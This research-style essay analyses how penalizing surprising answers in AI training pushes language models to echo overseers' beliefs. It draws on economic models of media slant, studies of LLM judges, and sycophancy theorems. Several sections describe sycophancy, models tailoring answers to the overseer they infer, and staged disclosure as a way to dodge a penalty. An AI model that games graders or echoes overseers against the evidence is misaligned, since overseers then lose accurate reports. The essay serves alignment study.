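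We can replace the guesser with an ordinary source that is right 95% of the time and knows it is not perfect. If it reports honestly, it will assert C in 14% of cases, as calculated earlier, compared with 10% for an always-right source. Asserting C therefore makes it look more likely to be ordinary. If readers never learn the truth, it can improve its reputation by sometimes saying the drug works when its evidence points to C.

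It will not do so every time. If ordinary sources never asserted C, any source that did would prove itself to be one of the always-right ones, and asserting C would become the best thing for a reputation. The model settles where ordinary sources assert C exactly as often as perfect ones. Of every 14 findings of C, they report 10 and misreport 4, or 29%. Gentzkow and Shapiro's general formula, for a source with accuracy a and a reader who gives the more likely answer a probability of θ, is:

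share of contrary findings misreported = (2θ − 1)(1 − a) / (θ(1 − a) + (1 − θ)a)

With θ at 90% and a at 95%, this gives the 29%. If the reader were only 70% sure that the drug works, the result would be 6%.

The slant lowers accuracy only slightly on average, from 95% to 93.6%, but almost all of the harm occurs when the reader was wrong to begin with. When the drug really does fail, the source says so just 68% of the time instead of 95%.

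The source gains nothing from slanting its reports. Once ordinary and always-right sources assert C equally often, neither answer changes the reader's view of which kind of source it is. The reports are also less accurate, so readers will pay less for them. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that if always-right sources are rare enough and slant persists, a rule forcing honest reports would make the source strictly better off and leave readers no worse off. A promise to be honest would not achieve this, because readers cannot check whether the source kept it.

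This result also weakens the case for treating surprise as a sign of incompetence. In the coin-flipping example, a guesser who understands the reader can say "the drug works" 90% of the time. Hearing C then leaves the chance of a good source at 50%. A surprising claim suggests low competence when poor sources make mistakes at random, but less so as they learn what their readers expect.

### What makes outlets slant less

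Slanting is risky for an outlet if readers might later learn the truth. Suppose that half of all sources are always right, that the ordinary source shares the reader's prior, and that its payoff rises in proportion to its reputation. In the drug example, the ordinary source then does best by reporting honestly as long as readers learn the truth at least 34% of the time. Below that, it misreports some of its findings of C, and misreports more of them the less often readers learn the truth.

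Gentzkow and Shapiro offer several kinds of evidence for this prediction. Weather forecasters get their results the next day, and when they give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. But people also act on weather forecasts, and may be less tolerant of errors that tell them what they want to hear. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore turn to sport, where the stakes are lower and people have strong feelings. They examined *New York Times* sports editors' picks for American football games from 1994 to 2000, allowing for the betting odds. The editors picked one New York team, the Giants, more often than average, and the other, the Jets, less often. Newspaper experts in Boston favoured their local team somewhat more than average, though they favoured another team more.

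Work on company earnings fits the prediction too. Analysts' forecasts are more optimistic for firms with volatile earnings, where an inaccurate forecast is harder to spot. The researcher who found this explained it differently, arguing that analysts flatter managers to get access to private information. The pattern alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

The model also predicts less slant where outlets compete, because an independent rival's report can expose a false one. But if one company owns both outlets and readers judge them together, the second will always confirm the first to protect their shared reputation, so adding outlets under the same owner makes no difference.

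Gentzkow and Shapiro tested the effect of competition by measuring how evenly 74 local television stations divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore before the 2000 presidential election. Across 58 markets, each additional station broadcasting local news was associated with a more even split, by about a third of a standard deviation. The result held after they allowed for region, population and income. However, it only weakly supports this model, because the measure does not compare coverage with what local viewers believed.

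Other economists expect competition to do the opposite. Mullainathan and Shleifer, whom Gentzkow and Shapiro discuss, assume that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, and find that competition ties reports more closely to those beliefs. Cummins and Nyman (2002), in *The Dark Side of Competitive Pressure*, get a similar result without that assumption. In their model, competition makes firms reluctant to act on information that is unpopular with consumers, and the firms make inefficient decisions when they know only a little more than their customers. Competition helps readers so much in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model because the competing firms learn the truth for certain before they report.

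### Training as a pay rule

Neither economic model depends on money or ambition as such, so both can apply to a language model in training, which has no salary or career to protect. Both are used to work out which report is rewarded most, and training moves a language model towards such reports whether or not it wants anything. The gradient, the calculated direction in which the training software adjusts the model, takes the place of the pay rule. The usual reward model, as Shapira and colleagues describe it, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, so the language model, like Prendergast's worker, is rewarded more for matching somebody's judgement.

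The reputation model applies less directly to AI training, since a grader usually scores each answer without remembering the AI's earlier ones. It can still apply within a single answer. If a grader uses the coin-flipping calculation to score an answer by how competent its author seems, "The drug works" gets 0.64 and C gets 0.17, even though the formula has no surprise penalty. A penalty with λ of about 0.22 would create the same gap between two answers of equal quality. A designer who adds an explicit penalty to such a grader's scores penalizes the AI twice for the same surprise.

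Training may also lack the incentive that stops newspapers from slanting completely. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers know how sources behave, so a contrary report impresses them more as such reports become rarer. A reward model that developers have stopped updating gives the same answer the same score however often the language model repeats it, so the language model can end up always echoing the overseer's beliefs.

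Prendergast's remedy of weaker incentives has a rough counterpart in training. Developers cannot remove the incentive entirely, because a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every answer. They can lower β, the pressure of training, which weakens the pull towards the overseer's prior but also limits what the model learns from the rest of the reward.

Both economic models assume that the adviser knows something about the judge's opinion, and a language model can likewise echo only an opinion it can predict. In the blood-pressure example, the worker reports 7 when the hint has a typical error of 2 points. If that error is 10 points, the best report drops to 3, and with no hint it is 2, the honest finding. Developers could therefore weaken echoing by removing signs of the overseer's views from the prompt, but this would not hide opinions that most overseers share. Unlike the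 worker, who hears a single remark, a model is trained on a great many graded answers, so a common belief that the drug works will show up in the scores even if no prompt mentions it.

Disagreement among overseers offers more protection. Suppose half of them give C a probability of 10% and half give it 90%, and nothing in the prompt indicates which kind will read the answer. The average surprisal is the same for both answers, so a penalty on surprisal gives the model no reason to prefer either. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly find that an outlet reports honestly when its readers are evenly divided between opposite beliefs. In another equilibrium of their model, each group reads its own outlet, which slants towards that group's beliefs. A single AI model could likewise give each kind of overseer the answer they expect if it can tell from the prompt which kind it faces.

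Reward may not be the only reason language models lean towards what their judges believe. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of human preference data released by the AI company Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. This fits the analogy with paid advisers, but the paper also cites earlier work that found sycophancy (endorsing a user's view at the expense of accuracy) in models that had only learned to predict text. A later check did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. A model could learn some conformity by imitating people who had bosses and readers to please, and changing the reward would not remove that cause.

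## Do today's graders already mark down surprising answers?

A grader can penalize surprising answers without being told to. A rater who is sure the drug works may score C as a mistake, and an LLM judge that learned about the drug from old articles may do the same. A model trained on those scores would be under the same pressure as one trained with an explicit penalty.

An answer can surprise a grader through its content or its wording. "The drug does not work" makes an unexpected claim in ordinary English, while "efficacious, this drug is" does the reverse. The two need separate tests, because a model can learn to write conventionally without changing its conclusions. (Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, which is a matter of sycophancy.)

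### When the answer key contradicts the judge

Developers often give an LLM judge a reference answer to grade against, so the judge's own opinion should make no difference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*. For each question, they prepared one sentence stating the true answer and another stating a false one. Thirteen LLM judges graded both sentences twice, first with the true answer as the reference and then with the false one. A judge that follows its instructions should accept only the sentence that matches the reference.

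In the "random swaps", the false reference was the answer to another question in the same dataset. For example, the reference for the number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126. The table gives results for five of the judges on about 1,000 science questions. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agreed with the reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepts the false answer when the reference is false | Accepts the true answer when the reference is false |
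|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |

Eleven of the 13 judges lost 40 points or more. The exceptions were GPT-5, which lost 2.3 points, and a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason before answering, which fell from 99.0% to 85.2%.

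The last two columns show that GPT-4o's 49.8% came from rejecting almost everything, not from guessing at random. It usually rejected the false answer because that answer conflicted with its knowledge, and the true answer because the true one conflicted with the reference. Qwen-2.5-72B more often ignored the reference, accepting the true answer about 77% of the time even though the reference marked it as wrong.

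Suppose a developer used these verdicts as a reward, with 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". With GPT-5 as the judge, the answer that matched the false reference would score 0.91 higher on average than the one that didn't. With GPT-4o, the two would score almost the same, so a model in training would learn almost nothing from the reference. With Qwen-2.5-72B, the answer that matched the judge's existing belief would score 0.30 higher than the one that matched the reference.

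An explicit surprise penalty could produce the same gaps. In the drug example, if the grader would otherwise give 1 to C and 0 to its opposite, λ would have to be about 0.04 to match GPT-5, 0.46 to match GPT-4o and 0.59 to match Qwen-2.5-72B. These figures only give a sense of scale, because the same judges might mark C down less than a random swap, which is usually far more surprising.

The study's other comparisons suggest that the judges' resistance grows with surprise. In a second set of tests, the false references were believable mistakes, such as saying Iceland is made up of glaciers when the true answer was volcanoes. On the science questions, GPT-4o accepted the answer that matched the false reference 60.5% of the time, up from 14.0% in the first set. Judges also departed less from references about fast-changing facts, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

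A more innocent explanation for part of this is that random swaps can produce nonsense, such as a reference naming Bing Russell, an American actor, as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A judge that rejects such a reference may be treating it as a clerical error, as a sensible human marker might. But the judges were instructed to grade against the reference, and clearer instructions only partly fixed the problem. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference, its loss on the science questions shrank from 48.7 points to 34.1.

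Asking GPT-4o to reason before giving a verdict increased the loss to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in every case the judge had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. When the mistakes were believable, the same request reduced the loss. Larger models did not reliably lose less. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 lost 42.3 points, and the 72-billion-parameter version lost 57.6.

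### Would the same judges reject a true surprise?

The swapped references were all false, so a judge that ignored them disobeyed its instructions but was right about the facts. In the drug case, by contrast, the surprising answer is correct and the grader's belief is out of date. A judge that overruled references only when it had good reason to could fail this test badly and still grade C fairly.

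One of the study's comparisons is closer to the drug case. Lee and colleagues took the questions each judge had answered differently from the dataset and used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. For GPT-4o, there were 327 such questions out of 1,000 on general knowledge. Judges graded about as accurately against their own answers as against the dataset's, and Lee and colleagues concluded that judges can follow a reference that agrees with them.

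The result also means that the judges did about as well when the reference contradicted their own answer and was right according to the dataset. This is mildly reassuring about C. However, a judge that gets a question wrong may only have been guessing, or may disagree over a word, as when the dataset's answer was "separationism" and GPT-4o's was "secularism". An overseer who is 90% sure that a drug works holds a much firmer belief than a judge in either case.

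In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) are more worried about newer models. They had GPT-4o and human annotators grade the same 50 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 among the humans. One question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The model being graded also answered yes, but repeated advice from its source passage about putting motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

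Sun and colleagues suggest that this bias may be stronger in GPT-5.2. They inferred this from how the model answers questions when a passage contradicts what it knows, and did not test it as a judge. Part of their evidence supports the inference. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim than if it agreed with the model's knowledge.

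Their other main finding about GPT-5.2 seems to suggest the opposite. When told to answer from its own knowledge, the model was right 89.2% of the time if given a passage that agreed with that knowledge, but only 33.7% of the time if the passage plausibly contradicted it. A model so easily swayed by a passage would, if anything, be too ready to follow a reference. The direct test of GPT-5 is better evidence about grading, and it shows that the problem has almost disappeared in that model.

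Even a judge that always follows the reference answer solves the problem only when someone can supply a correct one. On questions that overseers cannot check, there is no reference answer, so the judge has to weigh the model's arguments against its own prior beliefs. Neither study tested how fairly a judge would do this.

### Familiar wording

There is better evidence that graders favour familiar wording. Zhang and colleagues compared equally correct answers and found that one a standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being preferred. In four other sets of preference data, graders preferred the more typical answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, although GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the sets.

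Zhang and colleagues connect this habit to findings in psychology. People tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and they examine information less critically when it fits what they already think. The second tendency concerns content as well as wording, so some of the measured preference could be a penalty on surprising claims.

A surprising conclusion probably lowers an answer's rating very little, because the typicality measure averages log-probability over every token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose two 100-token answers differ only in their conclusions, and the base model, like the overseer, gives C a probability of 10% and the alternative 90%. The log-probabilities of the two conclusions differ by 2.20, but averaged over 100 tokens the difference is only 0.022. With α at 0.57, this lowers the rater's chance of preferring C from 50% to 49.7%. A difference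 of one standard deviation in typicality, about 0.62 per token, would lower it to 41%.

A model trained on such ratings would therefore have a strong incentive to write C in conventional prose and hardly any to stop asserting it. This holds less well for short answers. With 10-token answers, the chance of preferring C would be about 47%. The reasoning also assumes that the same sentences can support either conclusion, but an argument against received opinion may need less familiar ones throughout.

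LLM judges show a similar preference for predictable text. Researchers usually measure predictability by perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text easier to predict. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared LLM judges' verdicts with people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Of the six original judges for which they could compute perplexity, four favoured predictable text more strongly than people did. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written the text. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports the same tendency in GPT-4 when it scored summaries.

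Those models are old, and newer studies find a smaller role for predictability. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found only a modest correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between perplexity and a judge's preference. Other studies have tested whether predictability explains why judges favour text by their own model or related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), controlling for predictability reduced the measured preference for related models by 61%. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still preferred their own output when the texts were equally predictable. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) changed only the label naming a text's author, and the scores changed too, which predictability cannot explain.

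If training makes a model write more predictably, it might also make the model reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Developers who used such judges in training would then reinforce predictable writing in each new model. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this link in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had a copy of each model from every stage of training write short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family.

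Training made the models' stories more predictable, as feared, but hardly changed their judging. Measured by an outside model, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7 to 9% less surprising per token than the base model's, and for Zephyr the drop was 24 to 25%. When each judge chose the better of two stories, the researchers estimated that training did not raise any judge's probability of picking the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point. The estimate is uncertain because there were only ten story prompts, but an increase of much more than 5 points is unlikely even for pairs that differed greatly in predictability.

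This is compatible with the earlier finding that judges favour predictable text more than people do. Wataoka and colleagues compared judges with people, while Nik Khah and Bahreini compared judges with their own earlier versions. A judge could have developed the preference before the training that Nik Khah and Bahreini studied. The OLMo-2 base model already favoured the more predictable story by about 2.6 points on an average pair.

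Judges that mark down unpredictable text may also be partly justified, because they may be marking down incoherence. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality and could not do it reliably. When they made the model's choice of words more random, some stories contradicted themselves. They rated eight pairs of stories without knowing how each had been produced, and preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs.

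The wording of the question can reverse a judge's preference. One partly trained Zephyr model picked a jumbled copy of a story over the original in 87% of comparisons when asked which text was "more creative", but picked the original in 88% when asked which was "better".

### Overseers who trust the AI

LLM judges are trained on text about almost every subject, so they often have beliefs that an answer could contradict. Human overseers may have no opinion on a specialist question, but they do have opinions about AI.

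In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 48 two-choice questions to each of 106 freelancers in the UK. The questions covered surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and revised their estimates again. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

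Before doing research, the participants gave the correct option a probability of about 54%, averaged on a log-odds scale. Research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct option, but their final answers were right only 73 to 74% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by agreeing with GPT-4 on every question. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, but these produced no overall improvement.

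After participants did their research, their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many treated the answer as confirmed if they found nothing that contradicted it. One participant who couldn't settle a legal question went with GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct."

A person can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer after researching it. Suppose research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident in an answer and finds no problem should move up to 81%, even if the answer is wrong. But 30% of people who check a wrong answer would find the mistake and drop to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57%, but in the experiment it rose.

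Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. The rise could also have occurred because GPT-4 made its mistakes on questions where online sources are misleading. Only 12 questions had wrong answers, so a few such cases could greatly affect the result. Either way, people still believed after their research that the AI was probably right.

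This belief works against a penalty on surprising content. Suppose an overseer approves whichever answer seems more likely after hearing from the model. Let q be the overseer's prior for C, and a the accuracy the overseer expects of the model, whichever answer is true. By Bayes' theorem, C ends up above 50% when:

q × a > (1 − q) × (1 − a), which simplifies to a > 1 − q

The overseer approves C if they trust the model more than they trust their own opinion. An overseer who is 90% sure that the drug works, and expects the model to be right 75% of the time, raises their probability for C from 10% to only 25% and rejects it. If they expect the model to be right 95% of the time, their probability for C rises to the 68% calculated earlier, and they approve it. An overseer with no opinion starts at 50% and approves C if they think the model does better than chance.

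Overseers who defer in this way put no pressure on a model to echo them, because they have no view to echo. They also offer little protection against manipulation, since they would approve a false answer as readily as a true one. An explicit surprise penalty would not help, because an overseer who gives both options 50% finds them equally surprising, with a surprisal of 0.69 each. The penalty would therefore reduce the scores of true and false answers equally.

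A doctor who has prescribed the drug for years and is 99% sure that it works will approve C only if they trust the model to be right more than 99% of the time, or if they read the trials and change their mind.

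## How does a surprise penalty relate to sycophancy?

A sycophantic model agrees with the user, while an echoing model agrees with the overseer, who may not know the user. A surprise penalty can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on whether the overseer shares the user's mistake.

### Whose view does the model agree with?

In the simplest case of sycophancy, a model agrees with a view the user states, as when a patient writes that a drug works and asks the model to confirm it. A model can also infer the user's unstated view and agree with that. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of assistants with long-term memory, includes cases where an assistant bends a factual answer towards beliefs it has stored about the user, or towards attributes it has inferred. A surprise penalty rewards agreement with a third view, the overseer's prior.

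Models can adjust to a judge they know only from a description. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four language models' positions on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They then described a judge likely to hold the opposite view and asked each model which side it would like to argue. The models often switched sides, but rarely did so without the description. The prompt told them to convince the judge, so they were partly following instructions, and the questions had no correct answers. Still, the models inferred the judge's probable view and picked a position to match, without any training on that judge's scores.

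The three targets can conflict. In the drug example, suppose that C is true (the drug does not work) and that the overseer is 90% sure one way or the other. The surprise penalty then creates a gap of 2.20λ between the two answers:

| User believes | Overseer believes | Answer the penalty favours |
|---|---|---|
| The drug works | It does not | C, which corrects the user |
| The drug works | It works | "The drug works", which repeats the user's error |
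| The drug does not work | It does not | C, which agrees with the user |
| The drug does not work | It works | "The drug works", which contradicts a user who is right |

A test for sycophancy would catch the error in the second row but probably miss the error in the last row, where the model disagrees with the user and so looks independent.

Sometimes the user and the overseer are the same person, for example when a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. In that case, any mistake the user makes is also the overseer's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

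### When does training increase agreement with a false belief?

Shapira and colleagues prove a condition that covers any reward, with or without a surprise penalty. They assume the ideal end point described earlier, where training multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by exp(β × reward).

Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that do not. Write b₁ for the base policy's probability of endorsing it and b₀ for the probability of not doing so. Write E₁ for the average of exp(β × reward) over the endorsing answers, weighted by how often the base policy gives each one, and E₀ for the same average over the rest. After training, the probability of endorsing the belief is:

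b₁E₁ / (b₁E₁ + b₀E₀)

Subtracting b₁ gives the change that training causes:

change in agreement = b₁b₀(E₁ − E₀) / (b₁E₁ + b₀E₀)

If the base policy sometimes gives each kind of answer, every term except E₁ − E₀ is positive, so training increases agreement with the false belief exactly when E₁ is greater than E₀. The general theorem applies to any behaviour that can be scored. Training changes the average score by the score's covariance with exp(β × reward), divided by the average of exp(β × reward), with both computed under the base policy.

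The exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every endorsing answer gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections get 0 and the tenth, which is unusually well argued, gets 5. Under light training, when β is small, comparing the ordinary averages is enough, and agreement rises because endorsing answers average 1 and corrections average 0.5. Once β passes about 0.3, the few excellent corrections contribute enough to E₀ that agreement falls.

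With a learned reward model, the reward gap between endorsing and correcting answers comes from the people who rated them. The usual model of ratings treats the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to another as the difference between their rewards. If this model of ratings fits, the average gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer. Endorsing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections.

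Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that endorse the user's view. Such an answer may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's false belief and think that a correction is wrong. Only the second reason involves the overseer's prior, and better instructions about flattery would do little to fix that problem.

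### How often do rewards favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are, using factual questions to which a user had added a doubtful suggestion or a challenge. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and tentatively guesses that it can. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that corrected the user. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters.

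The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?"

Next, they tested whether the gap predicts how behaviour changes. They sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of samples, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured support and less sycophantic on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

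The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the change. The researchers produced the two sets of answers with different instructions, one of which told the model never to correct the user, and they did not control for length or tone. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a preference for encouraging prose. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one where the user suggests blue as an answer to "What is your favorite color?"

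If the reward favours correction on most prompts, training on ratings need not make a model more sycophantic overall. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, find that it often does not. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3), using the developers' saved copies from successive stages of training. Training on preferences between answers raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models' scores before that stage were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Much of the sycophancy had appeared when developers trained the models to imitate example answers.

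This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the change from one stage to the next and takes the starting rate as given. Preference training may also have had an indirect effect, because other models that had already been through it wrote many of the example answers. In all three families, the preferred answers activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. But the results weaken the common claim that human ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and none had a surprise penalty in its reward.

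### What does a surprise penalty add?

A surprise penalty changes E₁ and E₀ by a known amount. If the overseer gives the user's belief a probability of u, endorsing it costs −λ ln u and asserting the opposite costs −λ ln(1 − u). The penalty therefore adds a reward gap in favour of endorsement:

added gap = λ ln(u / (1 − u))

In the theorem, the surprise penalty multiplies the ratio E₁/E₀ by the overseer's odds for the user's belief, raised to the power βλ. If raters are unbiased and score both kinds of answer equally, E₁ and E₀ start out equal. Any surprise penalty then makes training increase agreement with the user's false belief if the overseer thinks the belief is probably true, and reduce agreement if the overseer thinks it is probably false.

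Suppose the overseers are well calibrated, so that when they are 90% sure of something, they are right nine times in ten. Users bring them many false beliefs, and the base policy endorses each with a probability of 5%. Assume for now that overseers are no more likely to be wrong on these questions than on others, and that the quality scores are equal. The formula then gives the following rates of agreement with the user's error:

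| βλ | Overseer knows better (90% of questions) | Overseer shares the error (10%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 32% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 81% | 8.2% |

At βλ = 1, the penalty reduces sycophancy on average, but on questions where the overseer shares the error, the model endorses the error more than six times as often as before. A developer who looked only at the last column would miss this increase and call the penalty a success. At βλ = 2, the increase on these questions outweighs the reductions on all others.

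Overseers probably share more than the assumed 10% of users' errors, because many false beliefs are popular. If they shared 30%, the overall rate at βλ = 1 would be 10%, double the starting rate. Sycophancy tests may not reveal such an increase, because researchers usually build them from questions with well-established answers, which overseers are more likely to get right.

### Penalizing agreement instead

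Shapira and colleagues propose a different penalty, on agreement itself. It applies only to prompts where the user is wrong, and only to answers that endorse the error. They ask for the smallest change to ordinary training that stops agreement from rising above the base policy's rate, and measure the size of a change by KL divergence. They prove that exactly one policy meets this requirement, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting the following amount from the reward of each endorsing answer:

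agreement penalty = max(0, (1/β) × ln(E₁/E₀))

When the reward already favours correction, the formula gives a penalty of zero and training proceeds as usual. Otherwise, the penalty reduces agreement only to the base policy's rate, so it would not remove the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found in models before preference training.

If a surprise penalty is the only source of the gap and the overseer is 90% sure of the user's false belief, the formula gives a correction of 2.20λ, which cancels the penalty exactly. But someone has to know that the user is wrong to apply it. An overseer who shares the error would not flag the prompt, so the correction would be missing where the surprise penalty does the most harm.

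A developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell neutrality from mild endorsement, and that a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement score from the reward. Using this adjusted reward to choose the best of several sampled answers reduced sycophancy.

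When the user is right, the agreement penalty does no harm as long as the developer exempts those prompts. But a developer who can't tell which users are right might penalize agreement everywhere. Suppose a user correctly says that the drug does not work, and the base policy agrees 95% of the time. With equal quality scores, an agreement penalty of 2.20λ at βλ = 1 cuts this to 68%. A misinformed overseer's surprise penalty causes the same loss of accuracy.

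An overseer's mistake can also make both penalties apply to the same true answer. If the overseer is wrongly sure that the drug works, they will flag a user who denies it as wrong. The minimal formula then gives a penalty of zero, because the surprise penalty already discourages agreement with that user. However, Shapira and colleagues also describe a simpler version with one fixed penalty for every flagged prompt, which would push the model still further from the truth.

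Experiments with other methods suggest that training models to resist sycophancy can also make them reject users' correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. The paper's own method, which trains the model's reasoning, raised acceptance to between 64.8% and 79.6%.

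*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across several methods. Methods that made models less likely to give in to unsupported pressure often also made them less willing to revise an answer when the user offered real evidence. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the network, which may be why they were hard to separate.

Training examples can teach the opposite habit just as easily. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always correct, and the models learned to confirm wrong answers too. To avoid both habits, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used each trivia question twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right, and rewarded the accurate reply each time. This method requires an answer key, which the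 overseer of the drug review does not have.

### A judge told to reward agreement

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, examined what happens when the reward favours the user's view but the model has better information. They gave the language model Qwen3.8-27B trivia questions from users who tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The prompt included a short factual passage supporting the correct answer and told the model to ignore the user's belief. The model could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, and it chose the user's 3.1% of the time.

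A second copy of the model acted as the judge, with instructions to give +1 to a reply that reinforced the user's belief, 0 to a neutral answer or polite correction, and −1 to a hostile one. The researchers calculated the ideal trained policy from the product formula, without training any weights, for 58 questions whose answers they had verified. The error rate rose from 3.1% to 6.4% at β = 1, 37.7% at β = 4, and 90% at β = 8.

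The judge had the same factual passage, so its instructions were to reward an answer it had good reason to think false. A surprise penalty based on the judge's own beliefs would have worked against those instructions. If every question were alike, the rise to 37.7% would imply a reward gap of about 0.74 in favour of the user's answer. If the judge were 90% sure of the truth, a surprise penalty of λ = 0.34 would cancel this gap. If it were instead 90% sure of the user's answer, the same penalty would double the gap and raise the error rate to about 92%.

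Dandapanthula and colleagues then tried to repair the judge with a limited number of verified labels. Whenever they drew an answer for labelling, they replaced the judge's score for it with the true one. They compared three ways of drawing 256 answers:

| Source of the labelled answers | Error rate after training at β = 4 |
|---|---|
| No labels | 37.7% |
| The original model | 33.5% |
| The model trained on the uncorrected judge | 4.8% |
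| The "envelope" | 2.1% |

Labelling the original model's answers hardly helped, because 97% of them were correct and the judge's damaging mistakes were about wrong answers. The envelope is a distribution designed to find such mistakes. It weights each answer in proportion to the highest probability that answer could reach after training on any reward reasonably close to the judge's. In this experiment, half of the draws from the envelope were wrong answers. Labelling every answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

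In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to write clinical notes for a judge that rewarded completeness. After the longest training run, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs when the judge had been corrected with the original model's notes, compared with 1.0% when it had been corrected with notes from the envelope. The untrained model's rate was 1.6%.

A developer could use the same sampling method to find the answers that a surprise penalty is about to make common. In the drug case, it would find many reports that the drug works. A labeller who had read the trials would mark these reports wrong, but one who shared the overseer's belief would mark them right, even if the developer had chosen the sample well.

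## Can a model avoid the penalty by revealing an unwelcome truth in steps?

So far, the model has had to give its whole answer in one message. In a longer conversation, it could reveal an unwelcome conclusion over several messages so that each one surprises the overseer only a little. This is called staged disclosure. In the drug example, the model might first mention that some recent trials were disappointing, then wait a few messages before asserting C (that the drug does not work). Whether this lowers the total penalty depends on the formula for surprise and on how the overseer interprets the messages.

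### Which penalties get smaller

Suppose the model has enough evidence to move the overseer's belief in C from 10% to 90%. It can do this in one message or in four that add 20 points each. After each message, it receives a penalty for the change in belief since the previous message.

| Penalty on each change in belief | One message | Four equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Squared change | 0.64 | 0.16 |
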